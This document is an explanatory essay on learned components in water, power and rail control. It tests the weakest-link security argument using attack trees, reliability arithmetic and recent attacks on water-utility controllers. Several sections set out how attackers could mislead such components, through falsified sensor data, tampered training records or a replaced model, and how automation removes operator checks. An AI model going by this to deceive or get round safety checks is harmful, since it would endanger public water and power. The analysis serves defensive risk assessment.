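# The weakest-link argument and AI components in water, power and rail

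## How water, power and rail are controlled, and what learned systems do there

The weakest-link argument holds that an attacker only needs to find the easiest way into a system, however strong its other defences are. It usually concerns people, such as the employee who opens the wrong attachment or the operator who believes a false phone call. Water utilities, grid operators and railways have begun to hand some of their operators' work to software that learned its behaviour from data, or to test such software for that work. Whether the argument also holds for this software depends a good deal on what the software can reach and who can overrule it, and judging that takes some knowledge of how water, power and rail are controlled.

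Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. A learned component is a part of a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists water treatment, grid control and train protection as safety-critical systems, alongside aircraft and nuclear reactors. A fault in any of these systems can injure people who don't work with the equipment.

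### A dosing loop, from sensor to screen

River water arrives at a treatment plant carrying clay and organic matter, much of it too fine to settle. The plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump, so that they sink in a basin and filters catch the rest. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, while too much wastes chemical and can make the water worse. The right dose varies with the river water and can change quickly in heavy rain.

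The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the parts of such a system. A sensor measures a physical property, here the turbidity (cloudiness) of the incoming water or the flow in the coagulant line, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and computes a command for an actuator, here the dosing pump, which carries it out. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats this cycle for as long as the process runs.

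NIST distinguishes three ways to run a process. In open loop, the output follows established settings; in closed loop, the output feeds back into the control; in manual mode, people do everything. Real plants mix these because control loops nest, and an outer loop can supply the set point of an inner one. A PLC may automatically hold the coagulant flow at 40 litres an hour, but a person or another system must choose that set point. Traditionally, a person chose it using laboratory tests, but learned systems now choose it in some plants.

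The supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLCs. Its server polls the field devices at intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), stores the readings, raises alarms and sends new set points down. The operator works at a human-machine interface, a screen that shows the state of the process and accepts changes. An operator in a control room sees the water only through this screen, and everything on it has passed through a sensor, a controller and a network.

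A safety function is a simple mechanism, deliberately kept separate from these control systems, that brings the process to a safe state when the process passes a limit. On a dosing line, it could be a relay that cuts power to the pump once the acidity of the treated water leaves a fixed band, regardless of commands from the PLC or the SCADA server. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of the lowest level and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of the highest, which requires more redundancy and more rigorous testing.

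### The counterparts in a grid control room and on a railway

A transmission grid has the same parts, spread across a country. The sensors measure voltage, current and power flow. The actuators are breakers and the controls of power stations, and remote terminal units in the substations do roughly what a PLC does in the water plant. Protective relays provide the safety function by opening a breaker when they detect a fault or an overload. NIST notes that most devices of this kind have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre.

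Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that control room operators must keep every line within its thermal limit, keep the voltage within a safe range, and balance generation against load. They cannot do this by sending power from a chosen station to a chosen customer, because physical laws determine how current spreads over the network. If one line goes out of service, its current shifts to the remaining lines, which may then overload.

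When a power line nears its limit, operators can have power stations change their output, which is called redispatch and costs money. They can also reconfigure the network at almost no cost, by disconnecting or reconnecting a line or by regrouping the connections inside a substation so that one node becomes two. Van der Sar and colleagues consider reconfiguration underused, partly because there are too many possible combinations for conventional optimisation methods to handle.

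On a railway, the sensors include track circuits and axle counters, which detect whether a train occupies a section of track. The actuators are the signals, the train's brakes and the motors that move the points. In NIST's example of a rail control centre, the SCADA system polls each section for the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and it can stop a train from entering a section that is flooded or already occupied.

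Railways split the safety function between two mechanisms. The interlocking blocks any combination of points and signals that would put two trains on conflicting routes. Train protection compares a train's speed and position with what the signals permit, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The signaller still sets routes and deals with disruption, and the driver controls the train and watches the track ahead.

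How much of the driver's work the equipment has taken over is what the grades of automation measure:

- At grade 0 the driver runs on sight, without train protection.
- At grade 1 the driver still does everything, with train protection as a backstop.
- At grade 2 the equipment drives from one station to the next, while a driver in the cab starts the train, watches the track and handles trouble.
- At grade 3 nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant rides along.
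- At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, date driverless operation (grade 4) to the 1970s, mainly on metros and other systems fully separate from their surroundings. Restricted access and platform doors allow the system to assume that the track ahead is clear, so it doesn't need learned perception to replace the driver's lookout. Half a century of driverless metros is therefore no evidence about how learned components behave.

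### Where predictive models and language models sit

Engineers commonly sort OT into layers with the Purdue model, which runs from the devices that touch the process up to the company's office network. For security, designers try to limit what can pass from one layer to the next. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* maps uses of AI to these layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. The third column of the table below applies the layers to the dosing example.

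| Purdue level | What it holds | In the dosing plant | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Turbidity meter, dosing pump | A source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the pump | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server and operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
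| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings and doses | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Planning, purchasing, reporting | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of plant and office data together, for example to detect threats |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that the utility has exported from the OT network. Their table covers "established and potential" uses, so some of those listed may not be deployed yet. Most of the uses at levels 0 to 3 end in an alert or a recommendation, except at level 1, where a model on the controller itself may balance loads or keep the process in a safe state.

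The role of language models could change. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a guest column published in Water Online on 30 September 2026, mentions warnings about connecting generative and agentic AI to critical infrastructure, but asks utilities the more basic question of what they should be doing with generative AI today. The learned components that matter now for controlling pumps, breakers and trains are mostly small predictive models, which have little in common with chatbots.

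A model's level also doesn't determine whether it can change the water by itself. A level 3 model is in the same row of the table whether its recommendation goes to a person or its output is wired to the PLC, but it can act by itself only when wired to the PLC.

### Advising and acting in water treatment

A learned component advises if an operator has to read its output and do something before anything physical changes. It acts if its output reaches a controller without that step. The South Korean firm SK Ecoplant has announced a move from advising to acting, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. The firm's existing AI only suggested settings to the operators of its water treatment facilities and incinerators, but it is now to choose the settings and apply them without operator intervention. The model need not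 change much for this, but the move removes the person who could notice a wrong command and stop it.

The line between AI that advises and AI that controls is not always clear, because an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it still formally makes the decision. CISA and its partners list this dependence as a risk because staff may miss safety-related information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

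The best-documented case of a learned component that acts comes from K-water, South Korea's public water corporation. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a slide deck from the utility, compares the old and new ways of dosing coagulant. In the old way, an operator tests the raw water in the plant's laboratory, chooses a dose by comparing the result with a reference table of historical data, injects it, then checks the water and corrects the dose by hand. Shin says that responding to a sudden change in water quality this way takes more than 30 minutes.

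K-water's software now reads temperature, acidity, turbidity and electrical conductivity in real time. It sorts the raw water into one of ten types, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae. Regression models then predict the injection rate, and the system doses automatically. The software then monitors water quality and adjusts the dose. K-water has therefore automated both parts of the operator's task, choosing the dose and routinely checking the result.

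None of this requires exotic machine learning. Shin names random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and nearest-neighbour methods, which look for similar cases in past data. The models train on one to three years of operating and experimental data and recalculate every one to five minutes. Shin describes the same arrangement for all eight processes in the plant, where models also set:

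- the opening of the inlet valves
- the speed of the mixers
- the chlorine and ozone rates
- the timetable of the sludge collectors
- the schedule of the filters, with the electricity tariff among the inputs

Other learned systems in the same plants only advise, and a person still has to go and look. One analyses pump vibration for faults such as worn bearings and raises an alert, and another scans camera images for fire, leaks and intruders. These are the anomaly detectors of CISA's level 2.

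K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports that the pilot at the Hwaseong plant was completed in April 2022 and describes AI that switches pumps on and off. It also announced a plan to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and Shin's slides of October 2025 describe the 43 as established. The number of installations does not measure how many hours a day each plant doses without an operator's approval.

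A Tokyo Metropolitan Government summary of presentations that covers Hwaseong describes human involvement in the AI-calculated injection rates as minimal. The software now makes a decision that operators used to make many times a day. Operators still work at the plant, and the summary lists 25 employees, working two shifts in teams of four.

The claimed benefits deserve some caution because nearly all the evidence comes from K-water itself. Shin reports a 4% reduction in chemicals from a small early project at Hwaseong, the first to apply the technology to chemical dosing, and K-water's page gives a reduction of more than 4% in chemical costs. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, puts the reduction in chemical use at 14%. The figures may cover different periods or different parts of the plant. Shin's "zero human error"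 is a slogan, since people can still cause dosing errors by training the software on bad records.

Huang, Chen and colleagues observe in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that coagulant dosing typically relies on operators' subjective judgment, and that most machine-learning solutions learn from those same judgments. Water quality is unstable because different operators dose differently. A model trained on their records can react faster than the operators without choosing doses any better.

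Like K-water, the waterworks of the South Korean city of Daejeon has announced such a system. Its AI-based automatic coagulant system at the Wolpyeong plant has been fully operational since May 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*). These two utilities show that learned components do act on drinking water, but because both are in one country, they are little evidence of how common this is elsewhere.

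### Forecasts and switching in the power grid

Grid operators have to plan ahead because generation must match load at every moment and large power stations cannot start immediately. They therefore work from forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Machine learning suits forecasting well because there are years of records to learn from, and operators can soon check each forecast against the actual value.

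The documented deployment here is in Texas. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, lists applications of machine learning in grid operation and planning, including ERCOT's own. It describes decision-support systems that can give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations, so that they make faster, better-informed decisions in critical moments. These systems advise staff and do not open breakers themselves. In North America, operators certified by the continent's reliability body make the control-room decisions.

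A forecasting model can still have a large effect even if it has no authority to control equipment. If operators schedule tomorrow's power stations using a learned model's estimate of load, an error in that estimate affects the physical grid even when everyone does their job correctly. The operator can check the model's recommendation but may have no second forecast to compare it with.

Reconfiguration is the task where researchers want learned systems to go further. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which use reinforcement learning, a method in which software (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. RTE supplies a simulator that advances in steps of five minutes. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state of the grid $s_t$, such as the flows on the lines, takes an action $a_t$, such as switching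 a line, and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Training searches for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this weighted sum of rewards as large as possible on average:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula is useful because it covers a whole sequence of steps. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that many conventional methods treat the grid as a single snapshot, although a switching action that relieves one line now can cause problems an hour later.

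The agent acts directly in the simulator, but van der Sar and colleagues present the technique as one that could assist control-room operators by finding cheap options they currently overlook. A good competition score is evidence only of how well the agent performs in the simulator, not that it would help operators or that any grid operator lets an agent switch real lines.

### Obstacles and signals on open track

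Metro builders fenced off their tracks and so avoided the railway task that calls for learned perception, which is monitoring the track and its surroundings. Conventional lines have level crossings, open platforms and, in cities, mixed traffic. Bätz and colleagues write that a driverless train on these lines needs sensors that can detect obstacles on or near the track, interpret what passengers are doing, recognise encroaching vegetation and blocked tracks, and find signals and read their aspects (what they currently display). State-of-the-art systems rely mainly on cameras and machine learning for this.

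Bätz and colleagues, several of whom work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, offer a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. They call the existing public datasets limited in size and representativeness, and think the lack of a common test hinders the whole field. The benchmark's largest dataset has 2,500 images in which rails and seven kinds of object are labelled, including trains, signals, road vehicles and people. Another 740 images show vegetation. Some of the footage comes from YouTube channels whose owners gave permission. The object test covers only part of the driver's task, because a model has to mark where a signal is but not read what it shows.

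The clear example of driverless rail service is the closed metro, which runs without learned perception. RAIL-BENCH documents research on learned perception but no service that uses it, and a benchmark cannot establish whether some railway already uses such a system on an open line. The risk would depend as much on the grade of automation as on the model. At grade 2, a learned obstacle detector could advise a driver who is also watching the track, but at grade 4 it would have to act alone. The older safety functions, interlocking and train protection, would not help it much there, because they keep trains apart and within their speed limits but generally do not detect a person, a car or a fallen tree.

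## The weakest-link argument, premise by premise

Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* (2001), take the usual form of the argument from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who called people "the weakest link in the chain". They also cite the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who told a US Senate committee that he had obtained more passwords by tricking users than by cracking them.

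Sasse and colleagues, who study how people use computers, accept that users' behaviour lets attackers in, but object to the blame that comes with calling users the weakest link. Security staff at the telecoms company BT believed that a few careless employees caused the rising number of password resets, but six months of helpdesk logs traced 91.7% of the resets to ordinary users. BT employees in a related survey had an average of 16 passwords each. People can't remember 16 strong passwords that keep changing, so they write them down, and a thief can find the note. Sasse and colleagues compare the label to the "human error" mindset that, in their view, held back the design of safety-critical systems until the late 1980s.

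Their criticism applies equally to software. How weak a part is depends on its task and the support it gets. A dosing model that relies on a single turbidity meter is weak against a false reading from that meter, and adding a second meter might protect the plant more than improving the model would. So showing that someone can mislead a model doesn't yet show that the model is what needs fixing.

### What makes something a weakest-link system

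Economists give "weakest link" an exact meaning in the study of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group regardless of who paid. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual contributions to a public good don't always add up. If each person is responsible for one link of a chain, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied this to computer systems that several people build and maintain. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the efforts of two parties, and let $P(F)$ be the probability that the system works. Varian distinguishes three cases:

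- total effort, where $F = x_1 + x_2$
- weakest link, where $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$
- best shot, where $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$

He illustrates them with a walled city under attack. The wall is a total-effort defence if its strength depends on the combined labour of its builders, and a weakest-link defence if its height varies and the enemy crosses at the lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, they form a best-shot defence.

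Each party $i$ gains $v_i$ if the system works and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort. It keeps adding effort until another unit costs more than it brings in, so a party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost does more. Under total effort and best shot, the party with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the other free rides. Under weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the party with the lowest ratio, so that party determines the reliability of the whole system.

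The difference can be large. In an invented example, a water utility gains 20 if its dosing system works, the vendor of the dosing model gains only 3, and effort costs each of them 1 per unit. Let reliability at effort $x$ be $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, so each extra unit of effort adds less. Acting in its own interest, the utility stops when $20e^{-x} = 1$, at a reliability of 95%, and the vendor stops when $3e^{-x} = 1$, at 67%. The system reaches 95% if the utility's work can make up for the vendor's, but at most 67% if it is only as good as its worse-maintained part. In the second case, the two would choose 91% if they maximised their joint benefit.

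Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties with differing costs join, because it is more likely that one of them has a very high cost of effort. If the parties are identical, their number makes no difference. A learned component often brings new parties into a plant, such as the firm that trains the model and whoever looks after its data, and their stakes in the water supply may differ a lot from the utility's.

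Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule reduces the usual shortfall in public goods, because anyone who slacks lowers the total. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But parties that match each other's effort only reach the level of the one that cares least. To get beyond that level, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and any party that falls short of it pays for the failure.

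Real systems mix the cases. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats weakest link and best shot as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker link" and "better shot" situations. In a treatment plant, a sensor, a model and a controller in series come close to a weakest-link chain. If the acidity relay sits behind them as a separate safety function, the arrangement looks more like Varian's several walls. The same model can therefore be much more critical in one plant than in another.

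### The cost of an attack, and the probability of a fault

In these models, reliability falls because somebody puts in less effort. An attacker looks for the place where that happened. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to represent that search. The attacker's goal sits at the top of a diagram, with the ways of reaching it below, each broken down into smaller steps. In the first example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping, however, requires both that the thief listen in and that the owner say the combination aloud.

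Schneier then puts a cost on each step. Where there are alternatives, the cost of the goal is that of the cheapest one, and where the attacker needs several steps together, their costs add up. For a whole system this gives

$$C = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{s \in \pi} c_s$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all attack paths, $\pi$ is one of them, and $c_s$ is the cost of step $s$ on that path. An attack path here means a set of steps that together suffice to cause harm. The cost can stand for money, time, skill or the risk of getting caught, as long as the whole calculation uses one scale.

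Because security depends on the minimum, strengthening one defense can help less than people expect. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. The owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, which raises the price of a bribe to $80,000. The cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief hires someone to make threats instead. Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users worried about the length of their keys. A longer key did not protect them from an attacker who could record what they typed.

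Faults that happen by chance follow different arithmetic. If a system needs all its parts, and part $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ independently of the others, the probability that the system fails is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability* gives an example of a system with three parts, whose reliabilities are 99.5%, 98.7% and 97.3%. Their combined reliability is 95.55%, so the system fails in about 4.4% of missions, although its worst part fails in only 2.7%. An instrumentation textbook reproduced by Technocrazed describes a design team that assumed its system would be exactly as reliable as its weakest component, then found that the stronger components failed too.

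Under this formula, improving any part lowers the failure rate. Making the most reliable of the three parts perfect would cut the rate from 4.4% to 4.0%, and making the least reliable one perfect would cut it to 1.8%. Under the attack formula, strengthening any path other than the weakest has no effect.

A learned component needs both calculations, the product for accidental faults and the minimum for deliberate deception. Its accuracy may decay as the river changes, or its sensor may foul, and these faults go into the product with those of every pump and valve. Even a good model adds a small chance of failure if the process depends on it. The assumption that parts fail independently also doesn't hold under deliberate deception, since an attacker can make several parts go wrong at once and would usually want to.

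### The premises

Applied to a learned component in a plant, the argument has four premises:

1. The attacker chooses the path.
2. One completed path suffices for harm.
3. The learned component opens a path or makes an existing one cheaper.
4. The learned component removes a check that nothing replaces.

The intended conclusion is that the learned component makes the system easier to attack. This doesn't follow from the four premises, because even if they are all true, an attacker may have an easier way in that doesn't involve the model. The argument also needs the assumption, rarely stated, that the path through the learned component is now the easiest one.

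**The attacker chooses.** This premise separates an attack from a fault, and it is mostly right, but attackers can only choose among paths that they know and can afford. Schneier stresses that organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks, while bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe anyone. An easy path through a model may go unused for years because the people attacking water plants know controllers but not machine learning. That protection disappears once somebody writes a tool that others can use.

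Many attackers choose the victim as well as the path. *CISA and Partners Confirm Additional Activity into Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs* (2023), from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, warned utilities that attackers pick them for the equipment they have and how accessible it is, whatever their size. A utility gains a lot against such attackers by being harder to attack than its neighbours, but its neighbours' defences are irrelevant if the attacker wants to harm one particular city.

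An easy path does not guarantee an attack either. In a short model of an adversary, Varian gives the attacker a unit cost $d$ and a gain $w$ from failure, and the defender a unit cost $c$ and a gain $v$ from a working system. If $c/v$ is smaller than $d/w$, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it from attacking. If $c/v$ is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. A learned component that is easy to mislead lowers $d$, which could move a plant from the first case to the second.

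**One path suffices.** This is true by definition, since a set of steps that does no harm isn't a complete attack path. The important question is how many steps a complete path needs. A wrong coagulant dose harms people only if the pump keeps running, the relay doesn't activate, and the badly treated water gets through the basin and the filters before anyone notices. Each of these conditions adds a term to the sum.

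The premise is stronger where the process leaves little time to respond or where no separate safety function covers the hazard. A driverless train on open track is an example, because the older safety functions would rarely catch an obstacle that a learned detector missed.

**The learned component opens a new path for attackers or makes an existing one easier to use.** It can do this through, for example, its training data or a new connection that carries its inputs. Tests have to establish how easily attackers can exploit these, and the results will differ between a detector, a controller and a camera system. The answer also depends on what the component's output does. A vibration monitor that can only raise an alert gives an attacker no direct way to change the chlorine dose, though it might let a failing pump go unnoticed.

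Automation also closes some paths. A caller who pretends to be from head office can persuade a tired operator to change a setting, but cannot persuade a regression model. That path closes if the model takes over the decision completely, but it stays open alongside any new one if the operator can still override the model. In the formula, adding a path can never raise the minimum, and removing one can never lower it. A learned component may do both, so finding the net effect requires examining the particular plant.

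**A check disappears.** The first half of this premise, that a check is lost, is true at K-water's plants, where the software has taken over the routine checking of the dose. It is much harder to establish that nothing replaces the lost check, because a plant can keep its relays and laboratory tests, and someone may still look at the trend on the screen every hour.

The quality of the lost check also matters. An operator is a real obstacle to an attacker only if he knows something the attacker hasn't falsified, such as the result of a hand-drawn sample or the sight of brown water in a basin. If he would have seen the same false reading as the model and accepted it, removing him does little to weaken the plant's security in this respect.

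### A worked example

This example uses invented, unitless scores for an attacker's effort. The attacker wants a plant to dose its water wrongly and has three paths. He can get into a controller that still has its default password (2), get in through a vendor with remote access (11), or feed the plant false sensor data (4) and then get the resulting bad dose past the operator (5). The utility is considering replacing the operator with a learned model, which would take an effort of 1 to mislead.

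| Path | Operator, default password | Model, default password | Operator, password fixed | Model, password fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller password | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Vendor access | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| False sensor data | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Cheapest attack | **2** | **2** | **9** | **5** |

The model lowers the cost of an attack through the sensors from 9 to 5, whether or not the utility has fixed the default password. While the default password remains, the model is harmless, because the cheapest attack costs 2 with or without it. Once the utility has fixed the password, the model is a serious weakness, because the cheapest attack costs 5 with the model and 9 with the operator.

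The general case is only slightly more complicated. Let $R$ be the cost of the cheapest path that avoids the model and the operator altogether, $a$ the cost of the false data, $o$ the cost of getting past the operator and $m$ the cost of misleading the model. Replacing the operator then lowers the cost of the cheapest attack by

$$L = \min(R,\; a + o) - \min(R,\; a + m)$$

With the numbers above, $L$ is zero when $R$ is 5 or less, then grows with $R$ until it levels off at 4 when $R$ reaches 9. If the model is easier to mislead than the operator, the loss can never exceed $o - m$. Whether the plant suffers that loss depends on how well the utility has secured everything else.

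If the utility keeps the operator and adds the model as a second check, the difficulty of attacking through the sensor rises from 9 to 4 + 1 + 5 = 10, so even an easily misled model improves security a little. This assumes that an attacker has to deceive the model and the operator separately. If one false reading deceives both, the model adds nothing. The model can also reduce security if the operator starts to rely on it. Suppose he checks less carefully because the model has already approved the dose, and the difficulty of getting past him falls from 5 to 3. The total is then 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, so the plant is easier to attack than it was without the model.

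The table also treats the paths as separate, though in practice they are often linked. Suppose the utility secures the controller by taking its network off the internet, and this also makes the sensor data harder to falsify, raising that step from 4 to 9. The sensor path now totals 14 with the operator and 10 with the model. The vendor route still totals 11, so the attack with the lowest total scores 11 with the operator and 10 with the model. The model's disadvantage has shrunk from 4 to 1 without any change to the model. Ordinary network security may be one of the better defences for learned components, if attackers need the network to reach them.

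Schneier expects real values for such a table to come from painstaking research and to change as attacks get easier. The example is useful for showing the order in which things start to matter, but the size of its numbers isn't meaningful.

### What attackers have used against utilities so far

An engineer at a water utility could fairly say that all this misses the point, because the people who attack water plants log in to controllers left exposed on the internet and don't need to deceive a model. The record of recent attacks largely supports this.

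In November 2023, attackers gained access to a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa in Pennsylvania. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), which doesn't name the town, attributes the access to weaknesses that likely included poor password security and exposure to the internet. The water authority took the system offline and ran the equipment by hand, and CISA knew of no risk to the drinking water.

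It was one of many. The FBI's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated December 2024), a joint advisory with CISA and other agencies, attributes the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, including at least 34 in the water sector. The devices had either a default password or none. The attackers replaced the controllers' programs with ones that did nothing and displayed a message that covered the readings operators normally see. WaterISAC called the attackers low-skilled and their tactics unsophisticated.

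In 2026, attackers again got in through controllers that were open to the internet, this time misconfigured ones from several manufacturers, but the attacks went further. A second joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published on 7 April and updated on 22 July, reports disruptions since at least March in government services, water and energy.

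Once inside, the attackers copied the controllers' program files and then changed or deleted some of the logic. At one victim, a modified program kept its normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies found that such changes had disabled critical shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting the operators. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

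A few days after the update, on 26 and 27 July, a new coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. It locked out operators and led to boil-water notices, though delivery continued, according to SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector targeted that month.

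According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), a legal briefing, utilities in at least seven states have reported incidents to the FBI. The effects included flooding and low water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers, so the utilities could not monitor or control them.

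The Clayton County Water Authority in Georgia lost service in parts of the county, but its spokeswoman told the AJC that she could not confirm whether the attackers got in through controllers (*Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*, 2026). The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency did not attribute the July attacks to any country. According to Mondaq, two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack. That is weak evidence, because one of them, CyberAv3ngers, had made several false claims about attacks in Israel, according to the FBI's earlier advisory.

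These advisories describe no route into a utility that runs through a learned component. In the example's table, these utilities fall in the first two columns, where the outcome depends on the default password, not on the choice between operator and model. For a utility with a controller on the open internet, securing that controller comes first, because an attacker who can rewrite its program doesn't need to compromise the model that sends it set points.

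This may stay true for a long time. In 2026, attackers were still gaining access through the weakness that agencies described in 2023. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech and his colleagues scanned the internet for a 2024 paper and found thousands of controllers worldwide that attackers could exploit. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security firm Frenos, told SC Media that it can take a utility days or weeks just to find its exposed equipment, rebuild remote access and review every controller. Many water utilities have very few staff for this work.

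Even so, the record is a poor guide to plants that have dealt with these problems. It shows which path was easiest for attackers to use against the victims, and it includes only utilities where that path was open. Utilities that can afford learned control may well be better defended. K-water, for example, is a national corporation, unlike the small American towns on the list. At a plant like K-water's, $R$ could already be high enough for the model to matter.

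The record also captures obvious attacks better than subtle ones. Operators will notice a hostile message on the screen or a changed password, but they could blame the effects of a week of slightly wrong dosing on bad river water, and an investigator might never look at the model's inputs. The lack of a learned component in these advisories is therefore decent evidence about common attacks but rather weak evidence about subtle ones. Since the incidents mostly concern water in the United States, they support fewer conclusions about grids, and fewer still about railways.

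The attackers' aims also seem to be changing. An attacker can cover a screen with a slogan using a password, but removing a plant's safety limits while the rest of the program keeps working takes some understanding of the process, and at least one group copied the files to gain it. Schneier draws a separate tree for each goal, and the cheapest path to an outage need not be the cheapest path to unsafe water. An attacker who wants to make water unsafe may be willing to pay for a path that someone who only wants attention would ignore.

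The utilities' response to the July attacks also bears on the premise about lost checks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026), they shut down the controllers and sent people to operate pumps and valves by hand, while officials said the water remained safe to drink. At Aliquippa, too, people at the equipment kept a hacked controller from becoming a public health problem. A utility that gives its operators' routine work to a model still needs staff who can run the equipment by hand, and they will get less practice.

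Finally, replacing a default password does not block the sensor path in the example. Passwords and network gateways keep unauthorised commands away from the controller. If an attacker causes a model that the utility has authorised to set the dose to choose the wrong set point, the controller receives it over the proper connection with valid credentials and carries it out.

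## What a learned component adds to the attack surface

An attacker could make a learned component choose a wrong set point by falsifying a sensor reading, tampering with the records it learned from, replacing the model, or getting in through the connection that carries its data. Many of these attacks also work on conventional software, so how much the model adds to the attack surface depends on what the plant used before.

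### Surface, vulnerability, failure and drift

NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it. The attacker only has to be able to try, so the attack surface includes well-defended points as well as undefended ones.

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes a program's attack surface in terms of its methods (the parts of the program that receive or send data), its channels (such as network sockets) and its stored data. Stored data counts because an attacker who never connects to the system can still write to a file that the system later reads, such as a learned component's training archive.

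Simply counting these resources would be misleading, because a program that runs with full administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than one with hardly any. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, therefore give each resource a weight $r$, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of getting access to it. The measure has three totals:

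$$\Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} r(m),\; \sum_{c \in C} r(c),\; \sum_{d \in I} r(d) \Big\rangle$$

Here $M$ is the set of methods, $C$ the channels and $I$ the stored data. Manadhata and colleagues intend the measure only for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers.

Attack surface totals are sums, so they always increase when a utility adds a model and removes nothing, even though the easiest attack may be no easier than before. A larger attack surface is therefore a reason to look for new attack paths, but it doesn't prove that the plant has become easier to attack.

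Manadhata and Wing define a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, and an error as behaviour that departs from the specification. A system with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities. These definitions are hard to apply to learned components, because nobody has specified the right output for every input. If a dosing model chooses far too high a dose for an unusual kind of river water, there may be no faulty line of code.

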